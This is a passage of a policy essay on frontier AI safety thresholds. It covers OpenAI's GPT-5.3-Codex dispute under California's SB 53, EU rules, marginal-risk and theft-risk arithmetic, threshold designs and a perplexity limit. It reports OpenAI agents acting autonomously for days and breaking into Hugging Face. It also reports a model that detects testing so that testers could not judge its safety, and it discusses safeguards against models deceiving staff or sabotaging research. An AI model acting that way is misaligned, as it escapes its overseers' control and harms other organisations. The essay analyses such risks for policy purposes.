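OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. For models at that level, OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend) to be in place before "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives staff or sabotages research while the company is using it.

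OpenAI had not fully built these safeguards. It had been monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) concedes that this monitoring would not have been adequate for the report the company uses to show that such safeguards work.

OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the safeguards. According to the framework's main table, a model with High cyber ability could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. OpenAI called this wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

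The column on dangers gives OpenAI's reading some support because it explains what the safeguards are for, but the column listing the safeguards contains no such condition. A second table in OpenAI's framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with High ability in any field. If OpenAI's reading is right, the separate cybersecurity requirement adds very little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 text, said that High cyber ability "probably" triggers the safeguards. The critics' reading is better, though it is not the only possible one.

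OpenAI's claim about autonomy was also uncertain. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes. It also reported that US government testers had seen the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. That falls short of OpenAI's definition, which requires a model to carry out a serious attack without direction, but it made the ability harder to rule out. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

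The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by failing to follow its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" and that its Safety Advisory Group had agreed the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any confusing rules before releasing the model. The state Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

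Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after operating on their own for days. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, also had a High rating. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asking "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI promised a technical report but did not say whether the models had reached Critical.

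OpenAI had monitoring in place for Astra by early August, which suggests that it could have built much of the missing protection for GPT-5.3-Codex earlier if it had been willing to use the computing power and slow some of its research.

### California's law and the advantage of promising less

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. It defines catastrophic risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but sets no limit on how likely they may be. Developers set their own thresholds, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

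A developer therefore takes on legal risk with every firm promise. Suppose one company promises to halt training unless an outside auditor approves its safeguards, while another says it will consider an audit. If both continue training without an audit, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence that companies respond to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher says the compliance document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher's article presents the Midas Project's own findings, and the Midas Project is a party to the OpenAI dispute. However, Stelling and colleagues also judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive than the compliance document.

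This is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it, because a document written to satisfy a law will often contain only what the law requires, whatever the penalty. OpenAI also wrote a separate compliance document but still relied on its main framework. SB 53 also cannot have been the original reason Anthropic dropped its duty to pause, because Karnofsky began arguing for that change in February 2025, about seven months before the law was signed.

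OpenAI's reaction to the Codex dispute is a second, weaker sign of the effect. The company said future versions of its framework would state the narrower meaning more clearly. SB 53 allows this, since it penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for loosening it. The law makes unannounced changes harder, because a developer must publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change. xAI and Google DeepMind faced no such rule when they revised their frameworks in 2025.

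The fine is probably too small to influence many decisions. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, which is $1 million about every 26 minutes. Legal costs and the embarrassment of an official finding are more likely to make a company careful about what it promises. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, says the law's flexibility is arguably a strength, because AI changes too quickly for legislators to define good standards. That is a reason to keep technical details out of the law, but it does not justify letting a company choose how much risk the public bears.

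New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The accord that six technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026 is less demanding and gives regulators no threshold to enforce. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that holds companies to "robust internal controls".

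### The lawsuit after Hugging Face

State officials acted more visibly after an AI system attacked another company. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, a group of state attorneys general said the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena around the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

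California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls this conduct a public nuisance and accuses the company of unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it has strengthened its safeguards.

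If the nuisance claim succeeds, it could partly offset the incentive to promise less. A company can cause a public nuisance whatever its framework says, so a vague framework would offer little protection. But such lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong, and safety thresholds are supposed to make companies act before then.

### European rules and their first year

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI demands more than California does. A company that signs it must set its own criteria for deciding whether a serious risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if its model meets them. The code also prescribes much of what the company's framework must contain, and the company must send that framework to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

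These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Google's Deep Think release, the Codex dispute and the attack on Hugging Face all happened during that year. The Commission can now impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Larger fines also give companies a stronger reason to write lenient criteria, so it matters a great deal whether the AI Office challenges criteria that are too weak.

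The EU has postponed a different part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Most of its duties were due to start in August 2026 and now start in December 2027. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready and that some countries had been slow to appoint regulators. The duties were therefore hard to meet partly for reasons outside companies' control. The delay did not relax the rules on acceptable risk for frontier models.

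### Inability, cost or lack of enforcement

If a company's peers met a requirement, or the company met it soon afterwards, the company could probably have complied earlier. It could certainly have complied if it only had to wait.

| Shortfall | Evidence that the company could have done better |
|---|---|
| Six Seoul signatories published no framework | Twelve companies did |
| Most frameworks provide for no risk officer or internal audit | Both are common in banking, and a few AI companies have versions of them |
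| xAI released a model that exceeded its honesty limit | It could have held the model back |
| OpenAI lacked full misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, if its framework required them | It had much stronger monitoring for Astra six months later |
| No company stated an acceptable probability of severe harm | Weak, because nuclear and aviation regulators set such limits but no AI company has |

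Only the last shortfall looks much like inability, and even there a company could state a limit before knowing how to prove compliance. Cost explains the others better, although the amounts vary greatly. Hiring an auditor is cheap for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but holding back a finished model or monitoring everything it does means giving up much more revenue, computing power and time.

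Companies could avoid these costs because they faced no larger penalty for falling short. The Seoul commitments had no penalties, SB 53 took effect only in 2026, and the EU could not impose fines until August of that year. OpenAI improved its monitoring without an order from a regulator, after an attack that embarrassed it around the world.

However, a list of broken promises will understate how often companies cannot meet their own requirements, because companies tend to change those requirements before they take effect. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it had to protect its model weights from states, and OpenAI left its Critical standard undefined until a model reached that level. Neither broke a rule by doing so. Stricter enforcement would probably correct most of the shortfalls in the table, but if companies could still rewrite their own frameworks, it would also give them more reason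 to remove the requirements they cannot meet.

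## Should thresholds be lowered to what developers can achieve?

Anthropic removed requirements that it did not expect to meet, and Karnofsky defended the change as good for safety. EPA officials reasoned in much the same way about vinyl chloride in 1975. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Developers will not follow a threshold that they cannot meet.
2. An ignored threshold does damage, because people take other rules less seriously and assess risks less honestly.
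3. A threshold that developers can meet would reduce risk more.
4. Governments and companies should therefore set thresholds that developers can meet.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that none of three alternatives would work better: enforcing the strict threshold, stopping the activity, or publishing a strict limit alongside an achievable one.

### Whether developers would ignore the threshold

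Since a developer can always comply by not building the model, saying that it will not comply is a prediction that it won't stop voluntarily and that nobody will make it stop. This is a sensible prediction for now. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. (The word normally means AI that exceeds human abilities, though Trump seems to have meant AI in general.)

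*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues, however, that political will might grow dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that societies have made efforts on the necessary scale before. But its outlook on domestic regulation is fairly pessimistic.

Predicting that a halt is infeasible can also help make it infeasible. Leahy and Gabe discussed moratoriums with investors, politicians and AI safety researchers, and complain that too many of them would like progress towards human-level AI to stop but publicly support only what they consider feasible. If enough people do this, politicians hear little demand for a halt and have less reason to consider one.

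### Damage to other rules and to honesty

There is little evidence that one unreachable requirement makes companies neglect the others. Anthropic, for example, built strong biology filters under a policy that also contained a security requirement it did not expect to meet.

The evidence about honesty is better, since Karnofsky described strong pressure at Anthropic to find that models lacked dangerous abilities. But this pressure comes from the consequences of an unwelcome finding, and a lower threshold relieves it only by requiring less of the developer when a model crosses the threshold. Another remedy is to have outsiders assess the models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do at some banks. Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but says that companies have not given evaluators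 all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Lowering a threshold can also make people less honest. The people Leahy and Gabe criticise avoid outright lies but choose their words tactically. A company misleads the public more seriously than they do if it calls a threshold safe because it can meet that threshold.

### Whether an achievable threshold would reduce more risk

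A moderate rule that firms follow can protect people better than a strict one that collapses. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) writes that a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades. He wants companies to treat safety policies like new products, releasing early versions and improving them as problems appear. He thinks this approach may be the best hope of reducing most of the risk in time. He accepts that the early versions will be poorly justified, and suggests that critics look at how often companies revise them and whether they eventually answer the open questions.

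Whether revisions strengthen or weaken safety policies matters more than how often companies make them. Customer complaints give a company a reason to improve a bad product, but when it releases a weak safety policy, investors and rivals push it to move faster. In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks and weakened some commitments.

Asking for too much can also produce a bad rule. *We're not ready*, an earlier essay on pausing AI, warns that a campaign for a full pause might win only a partial one. Some countries might halt development while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but not improvements to algorithms, hardware and existing models. Companies could then get around the ban, or get it lifted by adopting protections that look better than they are.

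Whether an achievable threshold reduces more risk also depends on where the risk comes from. Filters that stop novices block most of the people who might misuse a model. But suppose states account for nine-tenths of the danger from stolen model weights, and criminals for the rest. Security that stops every criminal but no state would remove only a tenth of that danger, even if companies installed it reliably. A stricter requirement that stops both would remove more danger on average if it had more than a one in ten chance of working.

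### Who says what is achievable

A threshold based on feasibility depends heavily on estimates from developers, who benefit from low estimates. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to giving this role to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the grounds that his company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei could be sincere about the danger and still have a conflict of interest.

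Anthropic's lobbying gives some support to this objection. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Politico report on a bill that the company was offering to federal lawmakers in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The government could rarely show this while the evidence about a model remained ambiguous, so the developer could carry on.

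A month later Amodei asked Congress for much more. According to Common Dreams (2026), his proposals include safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further, and government power to block models found unsafe. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, called the essay very good but said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, the October draft. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws. Anthropic could prove him wrong by backing a bill with the measures Amodei proposed.

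Some developers have the opposite incentive, because a company that already has a safeguard can gain by exaggerating how easily its rivals could install it. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan, arguing that it would let established companies with large legal teams write the rules and shut others out. A regulator can compare rival developers' claims, but this won't correct a bias they all share, and every developer benefits from a loose industry-wide limit.

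### What an unmet limit is still good for

The public can learn from a harm-based limit how much protection safety would require, even if nobody provides it. EPA's goal of zero arsenic in drinking water served this purpose, although no water system had to meet it. If the only published threshold is what developers can achieve, people learn that companies comply but not whether complying is enough for safety.

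Unkept promises can also help people argue for a law. On 3 September, Sanders's Senate office quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and presented its bill as a way of holding the companies "to their words" (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The office also said that none of them had taken meaningful steps, which was too harsh because OpenAI had paused some training in August. But it could not have contrasted the companies' promises with their actions if they had promised only what they expected to do.

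Regulators can also use a limit based on harm to decide how much room to leave for mistakes. The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin, which Ziosi and colleagues say companies often leave out. The margin should allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, later improvements to the model and attackers who get around its safeguards. If the limit is 1 in 5,000 a year and the developer's estimate could be five times too low, the developer should aim for an estimated risk of 1 in 25,000. If it can only get the estimate down to 1 in 5,000 and the regulator sets the threshold there, the threshold appears to match the limit, but the true risk could be 1 in 1,000.

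If nobody meets a limit, people may stop taking it seriously, as Karnofsky feared would happen with Anthropic's recommendations. This is more likely when the company that misses the limit also wrote it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

### When inability is a reason not to build

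Regulators can often correct a limit that turns out to be too loose. If too many welders fall ill at the current chromium limit, OSHA can count the cases and tighten it. But a state that steals a dangerous model keeps it, so people may learn that the protection was too weak only when it is too late to fix it. A yearly risk of 1 in 500 may also produce no visible harm for a long time, even though it adds up to about 2 per cent over ten years.

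When the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible, being unable to meet the limit is a reason not to build the model. British safety law treats intolerable risks this way. The same reasoning applies when nobody can tell whether a model meets the limit. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that OpenAI's model Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. A rule that treated unproven safety as a reason to stop would have required OpenAI to wait.

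This objection is weaker if somebody else will build the same model with less care, or if a delay causes many deaths. Both possibilities are central to the dispute over a ban.

### The proposal to ban systems beyond human control

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. Their bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass Congress.

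In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who try to evade the pause or the ban, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to seek international agreements so that nobody else builds superintelligence.

A ban is a capability threshold without a safeguard standard. No safeguard would make a superintelligent system legal, so a developer could not object that the required safeguard was infeasible. But somebody would still have to decide which systems the ban covers. Sanders and Casar's published summary of the bill includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, which arguably covers models already on sale. But when they unveiled the bill, they described AI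 that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulating models case by case cannot work because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Common Dreams quotes them as fearing that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" under Amodei's plan. Their argument is a reason to prefer a halt to thresholds, and also a reason to doubt the part of the Sanders and Casar bill that would let a department approve models after the pause.

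Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his September essay, he explains why the benefits feel urgent to him. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

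The danger from authoritarian states is a reason not to halt alone, but not a reason to oppose a halt that China also observed. Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone who mattered. Amodei partly answered this in February, when he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to Sanders's Senate office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing.

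Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would oppose a full pause, as opposed to a slowdown, even if everyone joined. If so, Amodei's position depends on AI's benefits and on his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that belief, or of how Anthropic would discover that the belief was wrong. The promise to stop is an if-then commitment with no test for whether its condition has been met. Anthropic's long uncertainty about biological risk suggests that it might never find evidence clear enough to make it stop.

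Other opponents of a ban doubt the danger itself. *AI as Normal Technology* calls the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and predicts that AI will transform society over decades. If that is right, drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do more harm than good. The Hugging Face attack showed that developers can lose control of systems well short of superintelligence. That is a reason for stricter safeguards now but does not settle whether a ban is necessary.

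### What developers could do together

Some requirements are infeasible only if a company has to meet them alone. Rodriguez says that no company wants to slow down first, even if they all think slowing down would make AI safer, because rivals could then win over customers, investors and researchers.

In Amodei's September plan, a company can admit outside evaluators by itself, but common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress require cooperation among companies in democratic countries. Some of this cooperation is legally difficult, so it needs government help. A worldwide slowdown would also require agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination would let developers take this time without losing commercial advantage.

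A regulator should therefore ask what the whole industry could achieve under one rule, as the judges did when they reviewed OSHA's lead limit. But such a rule may not bind foreign competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right and Chinese developers do not slow down, an American rule would relieve competitive pressure for at most about a year. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger.

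### How a marginal-risk test raises the accepted risk

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described several versions of the marginal-risk test, which counts only the danger a model adds to what already exists. Meta asks whether a model enables "net new" outcomes, and Microsoft compares its models with other tools, including ones anyone can download. Google may adjust its security if a model is no more capable than widely available models that have not been shown to have contributed to severe risks.

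Suppose existing models create a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000, and a developer may release a new model if it raises the total risk at that time by no more than a tenth. Six developers each release two models a year, and every model adds the most risk allowed. After n releases, the total risk is 1.1ⁿ times the original.

| Models released | Risk added by the latest model | Total yearly risk |
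|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.010%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.011%, or about 1 in 9,100 |
| 8 | 0.002% | 0.021%, or about 1 in 4,700 |
| 12 (one year) | 0.003% | 0.031%, or about 1 in 3,200 |
| 24 (two years) | 0.009% | 0.098%, or about 1 in 1,000 |

The eighth release takes the total risk above 1 in 5,000. After two years the risk is almost ten times its starting level, and the newest model adds nearly as much as all the original models together. Every developer has passed the test honestly. A careless company would speed up the increase, because its release would raise the baseline for everyone else.

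The test is useful to a single company, because withholding a model may prevent little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a company that measures risk against a fixed date may fall behind less careful rivals and be unable to keep to its standard. But the public is exposed to the total risk. In this example, even if each addition were limited to a tenth of the original risk, the total could reach about 1 in 2,900 after two years. To keep it below 1 in 5,000, somebody would have to limit the total itself.

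### A rival three months behind

Suppose a developer has built a model that a hostile state would want to steal. As in the earlier example of weight security, today's protection leaves a 20 per cent chance of theft each year, the developer's framework allows at most 2 per cent, and one theft in a hundred ends in catastrophe. The developer has made half the required reduction, so its annual chance of theft is now 11 per cent. It needs nine more months to finish, and can keep the model safely offline until then. A less careful rival will start using an equally dangerous model in three months, with a 20 per cent annual chance of theft.

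| Risk of catastrophe in the next year | From the developer's model | From the rival's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer proceeds now | 0.0875% | 0.15% | 0.2375%, or about 1 in 420 |
| The developer waits nine months | 0.005% | 0.15% | 0.155%, or about 1 in 650 |

Waiting removes about a third of the risk even though the rival goes ahead, because it leaves thieves one target instead of two. The benefit is smaller if a state needs only one model and could steal the rival's whenever it could steal the developer's. In that case, the developer's model adds risk only during the first three months, so waiting reduces the total risk by about 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.08.

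Proceeding could still be safer if staying ahead let the developer influence its rival. To make up for the added danger, the developer would have to cut the rival's risk by 55 per cent, or by 18 per cent if thieves need only one model. Amodei believes that leading companies have such influence. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he also says this works to some extent for companies that are not in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The developer should therefore count only the extra influence it gets from leading, and subtract the harm from any acceleration of the field.

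| View | What the developer should do | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds that developers can meet | Proceed with the unfinished protection | It could finish within three months and keep its lead |
| Keep a limit based on harm | Wait, because a yearly risk of about 1 in 900 exceeds 1 in 5,000 | Good evidence that the true risk is at least 5.5 times lower |
| Count only marginal risk | Proceed once the rival's model is in use | Evidence that a state would steal both models, or gain from having two |
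| Apply one rule to everyone | Wait, while the rule makes the rival wait too | The rule cannot bind the rival in time |
| Ban systems beyond human control | Do not use the model if people cannot control it | Good evidence that people can control it |

Under the marginal-risk view, the answer also depends on when the company may take its rival into account. OpenAI's framework would make it wait about three months, until the rival had acted. Anthropic's 2025 policy also covered a rival that was "on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold, so it might have let the company proceed at once. Both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to stay more careful than the rival, and the unfinished protection would meet that condition.

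A common rule would have to exist already. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, writing an ordinary federal rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months, after which companies can sue. Amodei wants companies to set standards voluntarily while governments work on laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But a careless rival is the company least likely to adopt voluntary standards.

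The choice is hardest if nobody knows how to build the missing protection. Waiting would mean giving up the model until someone found out how, and the developer might lose influence over the rival as it fell behind. If it proceeded instead, it would accept 5.5 times the risk its own framework allows in return for influence that nobody has measured.

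## Designs for phased and conditional thresholds

A regulator can keep a strict limit and still give developers a workable way to reach it. The table sets out four such designs, adapted to frontier AI. Pollution and workplace laws have used versions of most of them.

| Design | What triggers the duty | What the developer must do | Who checks | What happens on failure | How developers could game it |
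|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal with a tightening interim limit | A date or a level of capability for each step | Meet the current step and report how far it is from the goal | A regulator or licensed tester | The developer cannot build more capable models until it catches up | Meet the easy steps, then lobby to postpone the last |
| Duties that bind only if rivals accept them too | Enough competitors sign up | Meet the shared standard | Inspectors with access to every participant | The company at fault pays a penalty, and the others may withdraw | Point to a careless rival as an excuse |
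| Floor set by the best current practice | A competitor shows that a safeguard works | Match it within a fixed time | Testers who run the same tests on everyone | The developer cannot release new models | Leaders hide or delay improvements |
| Temporary exemption | The developer shows that it cannot yet comply | Publish its reasons, restrict the model's use and finish the safeguard before the exemption expires | An independent panel | The model goes offline | Seek one extension after another |

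### Making each design harder to game

An interim limit reduces risk while a developer is still building the full safeguard. In the earlier example of weight security, full protection cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Suppose full protection takes two years to build. If an interim level of protection could cut the chance of theft to 8 per cent after one year, the risk of catastrophe over three years would fall from about 0.42 to 0.30 per cent.

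During the middle year, the risk would still be 1 in 1,250, four times what the developer's framework allows. If the regulator published both numbers, it would be harder to present the interim level as safe. The regulator should also check that the developer can upgrade its interim facilities, because otherwise the developer could later argue that replacing them would cost too much.

A developer that fears falling behind may accept a duty if its competitors do. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes a policy under which a company works out how fast it can advance safely and promises not to go faster. The policy makes an exception if keeping the promise would put the company behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". Without the word "demonstrably", a company could escape the promise merely by suspecting that a rival was less cautious.

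Evidence about rivals is hard to get. According to *Scientific American*, when Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing AI development, it said this would require the leading developers to take part and a credible way to show they had slowed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, dismisses Anthropic's earlier conditional pledge as one the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse.

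A regulator could reduce this problem by not requiring every developer to join. If five developers each have an 80 per cent chance of joining and decide independently, a rule that needs all five would take effect only about a third of the time, compared with about three-quarters of the time for a rule that needs at least four. The fifth developer could still profit by staying out, so the government would need to discourage this, for example by refusing to buy its models.

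The leading developers have the most influence over a best-practice floor. Suppose five developers block 99, 98, 95, 90 and 80 per cent of attacks in a standard test, and the floor is the average of the best two results, 98.5 per cent. If the leader's result falls to 95 per cent, the floor drops to 96.5. The regulator could weaken the leader's incentive to do worse by leaving each developer's own result out of its floor. The leader would then have to block 96.5 per cent of attacks regardless of its own result. Its rivals' floors would still fall if it did worse, so the regulator would also need a fixed minimum.

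An exemption should expire quickly if the risk is high. The developer with a 20 per cent yearly chance of theft would use up a year's permitted risk in about 37 days. If it had done half the work and cut that chance to 11 per cent, it could run the model for about 66 days. Both figures assume it then takes the model offline for the rest of the year. Limits on use could justify a longer exemption, for example if the developer kept the model on isolated computers and did not let it work on its successor.

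Extensions are harder to get when developers give their reasons publicly. If a developer says in January that it needs more time because secure chips are scarce, outsiders can ask in July whether it ever ordered any.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to how well their models predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out his case. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text held back from training.

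Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and let N be the number of tokens. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over the two would be 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower score means better predictions.

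Pachocki published approximate scores for several OpenAI models. The middle column of the table shows each score converted into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token. The conversion assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
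| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 50–51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

He wants developers to commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

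On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into two principles in a post for OpenAI. They propose limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They favour using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and want the test for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability because models have become harder to monitor.

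Neither post gives a number for the first limit or a date for adopting it. Tech Trenches points out that Altman and Brockman also do not name anyone to enforce the limits. The monitoring milestone is equally unspecified. If it is vague, developers could meet it by declaring that a new tool had replaced the old one, while a demanding milestone could delay development for years.

#### What perplexity captures and misses

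Many earlier proposals would limit the computing power used in training, but developers keep finding ways to build better models with the same amount. A limit on perplexity would cover those gains too. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a post by a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who made this argument. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. Developers can also measure it during pretraining, so they could stop before crossing a limit.

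However, scores from different companies are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln pᵢ over the passage is 200 for each. If one model's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. That difference is about as large as OpenAI's improvement since GPT-3.5.

Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's because both split text the same way and Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data. It reported a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte, which measures prediction errors relative to the text's length in bytes. They would also need a shared test set, because OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, which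 other companies cannot normally use.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes a finished model capable. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without reducing its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Developers under such a limit could stop pretraining just short of it and focus on later stages of training.

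It would also be hard to choose the right number, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while one from 0.70 to 0.62 would remove four-fifths. Equal changes in the limit could therefore allow very different gains in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

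Some of the criticism concerns the measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured perplexity, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

If a low perplexity score triggered a limit, a developer would have no reason to lower its score by training on text that resembles the test, and would instead gain from a test on which its model did badly. A neutral body should therefore choose the text, keep it secret and run the test on the pretrained model. Even then, perplexity would work better as an early warning than as the only threshold, because tests of dangerous abilities would still be needed to detect whatever a developer added after pretraining.

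Anthropic had not published comparable scores when Mowshowitz wrote. He urged it to do so, but thought securities law might prevent this until at least 14 December because the company had just sold shares to the public.

### Amodei's proposal to block models and slow successors

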